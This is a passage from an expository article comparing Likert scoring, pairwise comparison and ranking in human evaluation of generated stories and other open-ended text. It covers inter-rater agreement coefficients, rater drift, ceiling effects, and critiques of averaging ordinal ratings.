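# Ranking versus Likert scoring in human evaluation of open-ended language model text: reliability and variance

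## What raters are asked, and how their agreement is measured

In human evaluation of generated text, people called *raters* judge what a computer program has written. Researchers rely on it most for open-ended text (stories, poems, jokes, advice and conversation), where one prompt allows many good responses. A *system* is one of the sources of text being compared, usually a language model with fixed settings but sometimes a human writer.

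Suppose two systems, A and B, each write a story for the same 100 prompts, and an evaluator wants to know which writes better. The evaluator can ask raters to judge the stories in three formats. In a *Likert rating*, the rater scores each story on a short ordered scale, usually 1 to 5. In a *pairwise comparison*, the rater reads both stories for a prompt and says which is better; if ties are not allowed, the comparison is a *forced choice*. In a *ranking*, the rater orders two or more texts for the same prompt by quality. Ranking two stories is the same as comparing them pairwise, so ranking is a separate format only when there is a third text, such as a story that a person wrote for the same prompt.

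Some made-up judgements by three raters show how the formats differ:

| | Score for A | Score for B | Better of A and B | Order of A, B and a human-written story (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 4 | 3 | A | H, A, B |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 2 | A | A, H, B |
| Rater 3 | 4 | 4 | B | H, B, A |

System A has the higher average score, 3.67 to 3.00, and wins the comparison by two votes to one. Raters 1 and 2 disagree on each story's score but prefer the same story by the same margin. Rater 3 scores the two stories equally but picks one when forced to choose. The scores also show that both stories are middling to good, which the votes can't show because a comparison of two dreadful stories would also produce a winner. Ranking three texts gives three pairwise comparisons, and ranking five gives ten.

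### Why people still judge open-ended text

Automatic metrics are cheaper than raters. The best known, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and word sequences that a text shares with a reference text written by a person for the same input. This works acceptably where good outputs resemble one another, as in translation. But a good story about a lighthouse may share almost no words with the reference story, and a bad one may copy half its vocabulary. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, call such metrics mostly uninformative for this kind of writing.

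*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that about 95% still reported automatic metrics. Language models used as judges appeared in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Of the 679 papers that used a model judge, 254 compared its judgements with human ones. In a subset of 70 papers that Yang and colleagues checked by hand, model and human judgements of overall quality correlated moderately well, but for fluency and coherence the typical correlation was about 0.4 or lower. Because researchers also use human ratings to check model judges, errors in the ratings carry over into that check.

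### What evaluators use and what they report

Karpinska and colleagues surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to evaluate stories, puns, metaphors and similar English text. Scales and comparisons were about equally common. Raters used a 5-point scale in 24 papers and ranked two or more outputs in 23, with some papers doing both. Nineteen of the 24 labelled only the ends of the scale, leaving each rater to decide what a 3 means. Summarization researchers used scales more than comparisons. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) examined 58 papers from 2017 to 2019 and counted 32 with Likert ratings, 10 with pairwise comparisons, 9 with full rankings and 6 in which raters named only the best and worst texts.

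*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that evaluate long generated texts. Yes-or-no judgements were the most common format, at 26%, followed by pairwise comparisons (22%), Likert ratings (22%), purely numeric scales (21%), sorting into categories (13%) and rankings (3%). The review uses "Likert" only for scales whose points have verbal labels. The field usually uses the term for numeric scales too, and in that broader sense Likert scales remain much more common than comparisons. Ranking appears to have declined since the 2021 survey, but this may reflect the choice of papers more than a change in practice. The newer sample includes summaries, question answering and safety tests, for which "is this correct?" is a natural question, and only 13 of its papers concern stories.

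The older surveys found poor reporting. Of the 45 Mechanical Turk papers, 32 omitted the raters' qualifications, 35 omitted their pay and 14 omitted the number of raters. Reporting of agreement between raters has clearly improved since then. Van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, found that 12.5% of the human evaluations published at two conferences in 2018 reported any measure of agreement; Mei and colleagues put the share at 46%. Reporting of pay has hardly improved, with 29% of the recent papers including it. The typical recent study has three raters and 170 texts, and none of the 284 papers used a power analysis, which calculates how much data a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

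*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling and rating tasks from papers published from 2018 to 2025. Most papers named the source of their raters (90%), but few described any training (18.7%) or the raters' command of the language (24%). Because the search favoured papers that emphasised human judgement, the true rates may be lower. Papers that used raters to evaluate models left out more than papers that used them to build datasets.

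### Where the variation comes from

If the evaluator repeated the lighthouse study next month, the numbers would change. Scores vary for three reasons: texts differ in quality, raters differ from one another, and the same rater differs from one occasion to the next. A simple model keeps these apart. Let $y_{ijt}$ be the score that rater $j$ gives to text $i$ on occasion $t$:

$$y_{ijt} = \mu + T_i + R_j + P_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

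Here $\mu$ is the general level of the scores, $T_i$ is the quality of the text as raters on average see it, $R_j$ is how strict the rater is, $P_{ij}$ is the rater's personal taste for this text, and $e_{ijt}$ is the error that varies when the same rater judges the same text again. The evaluator wants to estimate $T_i$, averaged over all the stories of each system. When one rater compares A with B, the result in effect depends on the difference between two such scores, so $R_j$ cancels out, but personal taste and momentary error remain.

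Results can shift when the same evaluation is repeated. Karpinska and colleagues had crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) score the same 200 human-written stories on three different days under identical conditions, with three raters per story. The average score for relevance to the prompt was 3.71 on each of the first two days and 3.46 on the third. Agreement on coherence was 0.14, −0.03 and 0.13 on the three days, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. No worker could take part twice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of changing raters from any effect of the day.

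Measuring a rater's consistency requires having that person score the same text again. The same researchers did this on a small scale with two English teachers, who rescored 60 stories without seeing their earlier scores. In about 20% of cases, one of the teachers contradicted their own earlier score. That figure probably overstates the usual rate, because the researchers had picked the stories on which the teachers disagreed most. Still, some of the apparent disagreement between raters comes from individual raters being inconsistent.

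*Reliability* is the extent to which repeating a measurement would give the same result. The content-analysis scholar Klaus Krippendorff divided it into stability (the same rater repeats their own judgement, also called self-consistency), reproducibility (different raters independently reach the same judgement) and accuracy (judgements match a known correct answer). Stories have no known correct score, so evaluators can assess only stability and reproducibility. *Validity* is the extent to which a measurement captures the quality it is meant to capture. Raters told to give one point per hundred words would agree almost perfectly, but their scores would measure length. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement in this way. The coefficients below all concern reliability, so evidence of validity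 has to come from elsewhere, for example from checking that raters correctly order texts whose relative quality is already clear.

### The coefficients

*Percentage agreement* is the share of texts or pairs on which raters gave the same answer. It is easy to understand but hard to compare between studies, because raters who guess also agree some of the time. For example, two raters who each toss a coin to choose between the stories in a pair will agree on about half the pairs.

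Kappa coefficients correct for this. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement that chance would produce, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of stories and agree on 75 of them. If each rater picks A half of the time, by chance both would pick A on 25 pairs and B on another 25, so $P_e = 0.5$. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, which means the raters achieved half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

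This version, for two raters, is Cohen's kappa. *Fleiss' kappa* extends it to any fixed number of raters per text by counting the pairs of raters who agree. With three raters, an item scores 1 if they vote 3–0, because all three pairs agree, and 1/3 if they vote 2–1, because only one pair agrees. The average score over all items replaces $P_o$, and $P_e$ is calculated from the overall shares of A and B votes.

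Kappa can be low despite high agreement when raters choose one answer much more often than the other. Suppose each of two raters prefers system A in 90% of pairs, and they agree on 85% of pairs. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. If the evaluator instead records each answer as "left story" or "right story", with the sides assigned at random, each rater picks each side about half of the time. Chance agreement is then about 0.5, and the same votes give a kappa of about 0.70. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found the same effect in their own labelling work, where some categories had high percentage agreement but low or even negative chance-corrected values. Van der Lee and colleagues advise reporting percentage agreement alongside kappa. A note on how the evaluator coded the answers would also help.

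Both kappas treat a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5, which makes them a poor fit for Likert ratings. *Krippendorff's alpha* allows for degrees of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The evaluator chooses how to measure the distance between two answers. With squared differences, the distance between a 4 and a 5 is 1, and the distance between a 1 and a 5 is 16. Alpha can also be computed when some answers are missing, which matters when each crowdworker judges only a few of the texts.

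Alpha depends heavily on how much the texts differ, so a low value can mean that the texts are alike. The three English teachers in the 2021 study scored 200 stories by GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose sentences were grammatical but often off topic. All three gave the same grammar score to 24.5% of the stories and the same relevance score to 25.5%, but alpha was 0.00 for grammar and 0.54 for relevance. The grammar scores were bunched near the top of the scale (mean 4.56, standard deviation 0.62), so there was little variation between stories for the teachers to agree about. The relevance scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.49.

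For rankings the usual measure is *Kendall's W*, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how far several raters put the same texts in the same order. The evaluator adds up the ranks that each text received. If the raters agree, these sums lie far apart; if they do not, the sums come out nearly equal. With $m$ raters, $n$ texts and $S$ the sum of the squared deviations of the rank sums from their mean,

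$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

In the table above, the human-written story has a rank sum of 4, A has 6 and B has 8. The mean is 6, $S$ is 8, and W is 96/216, or 0.44. W has no correction for chance, so this value can suggest more agreement than there is. Three raters who order texts at random reach 1/3 on average, and an evaluator with few raters should compare W with that baseline.

The *intraclass correlation* treats scores as numbers and measures the share of their total variance that comes from real differences between texts. Suppose texts account for a variance of 0.3, rater strictness for another 0.3, and taste and momentary error for 0.9 combined. The intraclass correlation for a single rater is then 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. If only the order of the texts matters and all raters score all of them, the evaluator can leave strictness out of the total, which gives 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25. James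 lists six variants that differ in such choices, so evaluators should report which one they use.

A reliability figure can describe one rater or the average of several. Averaging over $k$ raters leaves the variance between texts unchanged and divides the rest by $k$. In the example, reliability rises from 0.2 for one rater to 0.43 for the average of three and 0.71 for the average of ten. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) points out that many papers base their conclusions on averaged ratings but report the reliability of a single rater, which understates the reliability of their data.

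*Split-half reliability* measures the consistency of a whole study's results rather than agreement on individual texts. The evaluator divides the judgements at random into two halves, computes each system's average in each half, and correlates the two sets of averages. A value near 1 means that two smaller studies would have given the systems similar relative scores.

### Low agreement on texts, stable averages for systems

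These measures can give very different impressions of the same data. Steen and Markert collected judgements of summaries of 100 news articles. Each article had its original human-written summary and one from each of four programs. Sixty crowdworkers took part in each of four studies, which covered two aspects of quality and two response formats. Krippendorff's alpha for single summaries lay between 0.18 and 0.43, low enough that many textbooks would recommend discarding the data. Split-half reliability lay between 0.91 and 0.98, even though the two halves shared neither raters nor articles.

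Averaging explains both results. Suppose system A is truly half a point better than B on a 7-point scale, and single scores scatter around each system's average with a standard deviation of 1.5. With one score per system, A will come out ahead only about 59% of the time. With 300 scores per system, the standard error of the difference shrinks to about 0.12 points, a quarter of A's lead. An evaluator can therefore tolerate raters who disagree about most individual stories when comparing systems, but not when picking out the best single story or collecting reliable labels for each one.

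The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, which is not the case when a few raters each score many texts, because each rater's taste affects many of the scores. Averaging also does not remove biases that the raters share. If most of them favour longer stories, a larger study will show the same preference with greater statistical confidence.

Split-half values also tend to be higher when the systems' scores are far apart, as they were in the summary study, where average Likert scores for coherence ranged from 3.52 to 5.25. With only two systems the coefficient is useless, because a correlation between two pairs of numbers is always 1 or −1. A better measure for the evaluator with systems A and B is how often the same system wins in both halves over many random splits.

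### The case that agreement is overrated

Evaluators often judge a coefficient against a fixed scale, and the scales conflict. Krippendorff proposed discarding data with a coefficient below 0.67 and treating values from there up to 0.8 as tentative. The statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch called anything from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". The kappa of 0.5 worked out above is therefore moderate on Landis and Koch's scale but low enough on Krippendorff's that the data would be discarded.

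*Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) reviewed 135 papers with human evaluations from 2008 to 2018. Only 24 reported agreement, and nine of those used a coefficient unsuited to their data. The average Fleiss' kappa was 0.53 and the average alpha 0.62, so by Krippendorff's standard most of the evaluations should be discarded. Amidei and colleagues concluded that the standard is wrong for this purpose because it comes from tasks with a correct answer, such as marking the nouns in a sentence, where disagreement means someone made a mistake. Readers bring different backgrounds and expectations to a story, and opposing opinions of its fluency can both be legitimate. Their earlier paper, *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (2018), traced disagreement to "ineliminable factors" of this kind and warned that evaluators who press raters to agree may end up rewarding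 text that is less like natural human language.

They propose reporting a correlation coefficient alongside agreement. Raters 1 and 2 in the table never give the same score, so their exact agreement is zero, but their scores rise and fall together. The 2019 paper gives a real example in which three experts scored 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, while Goodman and Kruskal's gamma was 0.98. Gamma compares the number of pairs of texts that two raters order the same way with the number they order in opposite ways. When the experts differed, the second systematically gave higher scores than the first, and the third gave higher scores than the second.

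Gamma somewhat overstates agreement because it ignores every pair that a rater scored equally, and such ties are very common on a 4-point scale. Amidei and colleagues note that it tends to be higher than other correlations. Krippendorff's older objection is that correlation shows only that one rater's scores predict another's, while agreement requires the scores to be the same. This matters less if every rater scores both systems, A and B, because a strict rater lowers both scores and the comparison still holds. If different raters score A and B, a difference in strictness cannot be distinguished from a difference in quality, even when the raters' scores are highly correlated.

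The argument is also narrower than its title suggests. It deals well with differences in strictness, but Rater 3, who prefers B, disagrees about the order of the stories, and a correlation will still show that. The disagreement may reflect taste, in which case it is sensible to report that readers are divided, or it may equally reflect carelessness. Van der Lee and colleagues accept that disagreement is informative when the aim is to find problems in a text, but add that in a test of overall quality it can also mean that the results will not generalize to other readers.

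Having raters repeat a task helps distinguish taste from carelessness, because raters with a real preference should show it again, unlike those who clicked at random. The two teachers who rescored 60 stories offer a little evidence on this. Apart from their lapses, they had disagreed because one of them missed a reference that the story relied on, or because the instructions didn't specify whether slang counts as bad grammar. After discussing the stories they agreed on 80%, though one may simply have persuaded the other. The researchers had excluded enjoyment of the story as too subjective, so the figure applies to grammar, coherence and relevance. The remaining disagreements arose because one teacher was stricter than the other.

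## Scoring each text on a scale

A Likert evaluation starts with a choice of criteria. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) compared methods for generating suspense and humour, using eight story openings in each genre. Three raters scored each continuation from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including relevance to the opening. Averaging the scores over raters and then over openings gave each method one number, which put the methods in order. Most Likert evaluations follow this pattern, and the rater normally sees one text per screen.

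Scores give an absolute level and can also cover separate criteria, so an evaluator can see, for instance, that a system writes fluent but dull stories. The number of scores needed grows only in proportion to the number of systems. With ten systems, 100 prompts and one rater per text, the evaluator needs 1,000 scores, whereas comparing every pair of systems on every prompt takes 4,500 comparisons. An eleventh system adds 100 scores or 1,000 comparisons.

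### Unequal steps and personal scales

The points on a scale have an order, but the steps between them may differ in size. *Evaluation of Instruction-Following Ability for Large Language Models on Story-Ending Generation* (2024) gives a typical labelled scale for fluency. Points 1 and 2 describe endings that are not fluent, while points 3, 4 and 5 describe endings that are mostly, almost and fully fluent. An average counts each step as one point, even though the step from 2 to 3 separates bad endings from fairly good ones and the step from 3 to 4 separates only "some disfluency" from "small disfluency".

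This can change which system ranks higher. Suppose a reader values stories rated 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at 0, 5, 6, 7 and 8. System A's two stories are rated 1 and 5, and system B's are rated 2 and 3. A has the higher average rating, 3.0 to 2.5, but the reader values B's stories more, at an average of 5.5 to A's 4.0.

Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that labelling the points on a five-point scale 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would carry the same information as labelling them 1 to 5. They cite evidence that averaging ordered categories can produce false positives, hide real differences and even reverse the order of two groups. Statisticians still dispute whether the sum of several related items can be treated as a quantity, but Syiem and Velloso find broad agreement that a single item, such as one coherence score, can't be.

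Raters also use the scale differently. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one reviewer who awards five stars to anything "not bad" and another who keeps five stars for products that exceed expectations. Such differences in strictness cancel out if every rater scores every system, but a rater who uses the whole scale still moves the average more than one who stays between 3 and 4.

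A single correction for each rater may not be enough. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) finds that a reviewer scoring AI agents can be stricter than a colleague on one group of questions and more lenient on another. Differences in strictness affected judgements of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly affected records of events, such as whether the video froze. Most questions about stories also require judgements of degree.

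### Drift

Raters' standards can also shift as they work. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, studied this with circles, whose true order is known. Online workers saw one circle at a time and placed it in one of ten bands according to its size relative to the whole set. They knew how many circles were coming but could not change earlier answers. When 240 workers judged five circles across every possible order, the circles' average scores were closer together at the start of the sequence than at the end. The workers seem to have avoided the extreme bands until they knew the range of sizes.

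In another experiment, 25 workers saw five small circles followed by five large ones, and another 25 saw the same five large circles twice. The last five circles averaged 8.99 in the first group and 6.78 in the second. Much of this gap is due to the instructions, since the second group's set contained no small circles and perfect answers would have differed about as much. The second group's own scores are better evidence of drift, because the same five circles averaged 7.94 the first time and 6.78 the second.

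Drift can make a rater's scores contradict what the rater knows. Fifty workers saw the smallest of five circles first, then the three largest, and finally the second smallest. Of these workers, 25 correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of them had scored the first as larger.

There is less evidence for texts, but it suggests the same thing. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one rater reported giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two raters mark which examples of a rhetorical figure in research papers they found annoying. One rater marked 5.6% of the 2026 examples as annoying in a first batch and 10.0% in a second batch, labelled on a different day. The rate was steady within each batch, so this rater's standard apparently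 changed between sessions.

Showing the texts in random order, with all systems mixed together, spreads rater drift evenly over the systems, so drift distorts comparisons between systems less than it distorts absolute scores. Random order doesn't help an evaluator who compares this month's scores with last year's. *Reliability of AI Agents* points out that if several raters drift together, their scores look exactly as they would if the system had changed. Having some raters score every batch helps to separate differences between raters from changes in the texts, but it can't reveal a drift that all the raters share. According to Wang and Pananjady, organisers of large examinations slip essays with known marks into the pile and tell graders when they deviate from those marks. An evaluator could do the same with stories from an earlier round.

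### Crowding at the top

When most texts are good, their scores cluster near the top of the scale, as the grammar scores of the GPT-2 stories did. With current models, this can happen on broader criteria too. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), university volunteers judged ten book-length texts, one from each of ten models, and gave average scores above 4 for relevance, coherence, fluency and diversity. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.17. The paper also reports that 70% of the ratings were within one point of each other, but raters will often agree that closely by chance when most scores are in the upper part of the scale.

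How closely scores crowd together depends on the rater as well as the texts. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the scores that people and a language model gave the same stories. On several criteria, the model gave every machine-written story the maximum score. The human raters' average fluency scores for those stories were well below the maximum.

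*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) reports new scores for English–Russian translations by seven systems and one human from a 2024 contest. In the contest's own scores, which ran from 0 to 100, seven of the eight were statistically tied on this sample. New raters with stronger qualifications used nearly the same protocol and separated the eight into six groups. They spent a median of about two and a half minutes on each passage, against 34 seconds in the contest, and marked five times as many errors. The leading system's score fell from 90 to 76. Much of the apparent ceiling in the contest scores therefore came from how people had done the rating. The new raters' qualifications and time may not account for the whole gain, because they also saw all eight translations together and had extra examples of errors to guide them.

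If careful raters also find few faults, the evaluator needs harder prompts. Kocmi (2025) reports in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the organisers of the same contest moved to more complex source texts. *North Small Translate* (2026) compares one strong system's errors on the 2024 and 2026 test sets and finds that the older set is nearly solved for widely used languages, while most of the newer set is considerably harder.

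### What an average rating assumes

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, use utility theory from economics to examine Likert averages. The *utility* of a text is how good a rater finds it. A system is in effect a lottery over texts, because each prompt draws one of the many texts the system could write. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between lotteries meet certain conditions, the person has a utility function and always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Someone who ranks systems by average rating therefore assumes that raters meet those conditions and that their ratings measure how much utility each text has. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey of 38 papers that used Likert scales, 31 of which treated the steps between ratings as equal and only one of which gave a reason.

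Even equal steps don't make the average safe, because the rater has to round. Suppose a rater values texts on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to the next whole number:

| | Utility of text 1 | Utility of text 2 | Average utility | Ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| System Y | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3, 4 | 3.5 |

The rater prefers X, but Y wins on ratings. Rounding adds 0.1 to each of X's texts and 0.9 to each of Y's. In general, let $u$ be the utility of a text and $r = \lceil u \rceil - u$ the amount that rounding up adds. If X is truly better, the average ratings reverse the preference whenever

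$$\mathbb{E}[u_X] - \mathbb{E}[u_Y] < \mathbb{E}[r_Y] - \mathbb{E}[r_X]$$

Because $r$ is always less than 1, a reversal can happen only when the systems are less than one point apart, which is common when researchers compare a new system with the best existing one. Rounding to the nearest whole number can also cause a reversal. If one system's texts are worth 3.4 and 3.4, they would receive two 3s, while another system's texts, worth 2.6 and 3.6, would receive a 3 and a 4. The second system would have the higher average score (3.5 versus 3) even though its texts are worth less on average (3.1 versus 3.4).

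The proof shows that reversals can happen, but not how often they do. In the example, all four utilities lie close to a boundary. If each system's texts were spread over several points of the scale, rounding would add about half a point to both averages and their order would stay the same. Inconsistent raters can have a similar effect. If momentary error with a standard deviation of half a point shifted each judgement before rounding, the expected averages would be about 3.4 for X and 3.1 for Y, which is the right order. Neither effect helps at the top of the scale, where every text above the last boundary receives the same score.

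The theorem also requires *independence*, meaning that mixing the same third lottery into X and Y in equal proportion should not change which one a person prefers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that real preferences can violate this. If the third lottery sometimes produces offensive text, a company may find both mixtures unusable and stop caring which is better, although their average utilities still differ. An average also understates the harm of a rare output so bad that a single instance would rule the system out.

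### Why a shared scale does not make raters comparable

Utility has no natural zero or unit. If $u$ describes a rater's preferences, so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Two raters given the same 1-to-5 scale may therefore use different values of $a$ and $b$.

Suppose one rater gives system A a 5 and B a 1, while two others each give A a 3 and B a 4. A wins on average, 3.67 to 3.0, although two of the three raters prefer B. The first rater may feel more strongly, or the other two may have read better and worse stories than these and be saving 1 and 5 for them. If the evaluator stretched those two raters' scores to the ends of the scale, B would win. The evaluator can't tell from the ratings alone whether to do this, because either explanation could produce them.

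Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take the missing condition from the computer scientist Craig Boutilier. Averages across people are meaningful if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outcomes and on the value of each. These two fixed points determine $a$ and $b$, just as the freezing and boiling points of water fix a thermometer's scale. In translation, an evaluator can come close to meeting this condition by showing all raters a correct and an incorrect version of each sentence. For a story about a lighthouse, no one can supply the best possible version, and raters would not agree on which version that was.

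### The GPT-3 story experiment

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed an alternative, *system-level probabilistic assessment*. Each rater reads several texts from each system and states the percentage chance that one system writes better than the other. The evaluator averages these percentages and tests whether the average differs from 50%.

The researchers tried both methods on stories by four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. From smallest to largest, the sizes are named ada, babbage, curie and davinci. Ninety crowdworkers each read the stories that all four models and a human wrote for five prompts, without knowing who wrote which story. They expected each model to beat the next smaller one, the human to beat ada, and the human and davinci to tie. They counted a difference as significant at the 10% level, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

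| Comparison | Expected | Stated chance that the first is better | First writer's lead in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage and ada | babbage | 68.8% (p < 0.01) | 0.64 (p < 0.01) |
| curie and babbage | curie | 63.0% (p < 0.01) | 0.32 (not significant) |
| davinci and curie | davinci | 57.5% (p < 0.01) | 0.24 (not significant) |
| human and ada | human | 58.0% (p < 0.10) | 0.82 (p < 0.01) |
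| human and davinci | tie | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.39 (p < 0.10) |

By this count, the probability question produced all five expected results and the Likert ratings produced two. At the more usual 5% threshold, the probability question would produce four and the ratings three, because the human's lead over ada in the probability question would no longer be significant and the human's deficit against davinci in the ratings would become the expected tie.

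The expected order is also partly doubtful. It is fair to assume that larger GPT-3 models write better stories, though davinci had a later version number than the others and so may have differed in more than size. The assumption that davinci's stories and human stories are equally good is much weaker. It rests on an earlier finding that people could not tell davinci's text from human text, but readers may prefer one of two texts without knowing who wrote either. The researchers also trimmed the human stories to equalise length, which may have removed some of their endings. Davinci's higher ratings may therefore have been correct. Such a preference is plausible given later work. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) found that non-experts rated model-written stories as more creative than human ones,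 while experts generally did not.

Without the assumed tie, the ratings put all four remaining pairs in the expected order, but only two of the differences were significant. The ratings were based on less text than the answers to the probability questions. Raters answered those questions after reading five stories per writer but then rated only the first story by each. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reply that lack of data can't explain the failures, because all their tests had a power close to 1 at the observed effect sizes. This can't be right for the two differences that weren't significant, because a test with that much power at the observed effect size would have given a significant result.

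The wording of the probability question may have pushed its results in the expected direction. In all three comparisons between models, it asked for the chance that the larger model was better, so a rater who tends to answer above 50% whatever the question would make the larger model look better. Only the question about ada and the human named the expected loser first, and its result looks too weak, since raters were less sure that the human beat ada (58%) than that babbage beat ada (69%). In a separate experiment with images, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked each question both ways round and found that some raters gave high chances more readily than low ones. They recommend excluding people whose two answers add up to more than 110%, but did not use this filter in the story experiment.

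This experiment is only modest evidence that the problems with averaging explain the weaker Likert results, though the theoretical criticisms of averaging don't depend on the experiment. Raters may also use percentages differently, so one rater's 70% may express the same confidence as another's 90%.

### Changing the scale

Evaluators can label every point on the scale so that raters at least start from the same description. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested this as part of a revised 0-to-100 scale for translations. They described five bands, largely by how much correction a translation would need. They also limited scores to steps of 5 and added a tutorial. When professional translators scored one translation at a time, the average gap between two raters fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. The stability of the systems' order hardly changed (0.964 and 0.962),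 and each segment took about 10% longer. The raters preferred the described, stepped scale. Because all the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much the labels contributed.

A detailed rubric goes further by defining each criterion and giving examples. It can settle questions such as whether slang counts as bad grammar, on which the English teachers who scored the GPT-2 stories disagreed. But raters have to remember the rules. Popov and colleagues criticise a standard scheme for translation errors for forcing raters into arbitrary choices, since its core version has 36 subcategories, some of which overlap. An oversimplified rubric can also raise agreement while making the scores less valid. For language models used as raters, *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that changing the range, sign or format of the scale moved about 20% of texts into a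 different category, and that adding a rubric did not reduce this. Human raters may respond differently.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales, which avoid most of the rounding. The gain in reliability may be small. Han and colleagues had ten crowdworkers judge the sentiment of each of 100 product reviews with a slider, a 7-point scale and a blank line on which they clicked. The single-rater intraclass correlation was 0.74 for both the slider and the 7-point scale, and 0.64 for the line. People agree more easily on sentiment than on the quality of a story, so the comparison between formats is more informative than the values. A slider's starting position can also pull answers towards it.

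The length of the scale seems to matter little. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The reliability of the 12 raters' average was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953, which implies about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single rater. The items came from six benchmarks, including toxicity and sentence similarity, and this variety raises reliability on all three scales. Raters could use fractions, so the experiment tested the effect of the scale's range, not the number of available answers. The results give no reason to expect a longer scale to be more reliable, but they don't show that five whole-number points are enough.

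### Correcting the scores afterwards

Per-rater normalisation replaces each score with its distance from that rater's own average, measured in that rater's standard deviations:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{y_{ij} - \bar{y}_j}{s_j}$$

Here $\bar{y}_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of rater $j$'s scores. Normalisation removes differences in raters' strictness and range, but it also discards the absolute level of their scores. It is safe only if each rater sees a similar mix of texts, because a rater who happens to receive the best stories should have a higher average. With only a handful of scores per rater, the mean and standard deviation are mostly noise. Following *Reliability of AI Agents*, an evaluator should estimate strictness separately for each kind of question. Normalisation does not correct unequal steps between points on the scale, and it assumes that a rater's wide range reflects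 a habit rather than strong opinions.

Ordinal models don't assume equal steps. In a *cumulative link model*, each text has a position on a hidden continuous scale, and thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2 < \tau_3 < \tau_4$ divide that scale into the five ratings. The chance of a rating of $k$ or lower is

$$P(y \le k) = F(\tau_k - \beta_s - t_i - r_j)$$

where $F$ is a cumulative probability curve, $\beta_s$ is the quality of system $s$, $t_i$ is how far text $i$ lies above or below its system's level, and $r_j$ is the leniency of rater $j$. The model estimates the thresholds from the data. If raters seldom use 2, for example, its thresholds will lie close together. Syiem and Velloso favour such models and give worked examples in the programming language R. In their sample of 94 papers on human–computer interaction from 2024, they counted ten uses of a cumulative link model, against 84 t-tests and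 71 analyses of variance. Some researchers try to avoid the problem with rank-based tests, but the popular Wilcoxon signed-rank test begins by subtracting one score from another and so also treats the steps as amounts.

The simplest ordinal models allow some raters to be more lenient than others but assume that all raters space their thresholds the same way. Estimating separate thresholds for each rater requires many scores per person, which crowdworkers rarely provide. An ordinal model can't recover differences between texts that all received a 5. It also can't show whether a rater who scores two systems four points apart feels more strongly than one who scores them one point apart.

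## Asking which text is better

A rater can say which of two stories is better without using a scale, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate the rater's thresholds or correct for strictness. Both stories must answer the same prompt, or the rater may judge the prompts instead. The evaluator hides which system wrote each story. Some raters may favour the left or right side, so the evaluator also assigns positions at random. This keeps the preference from helping either system, although the preference still adds noise.

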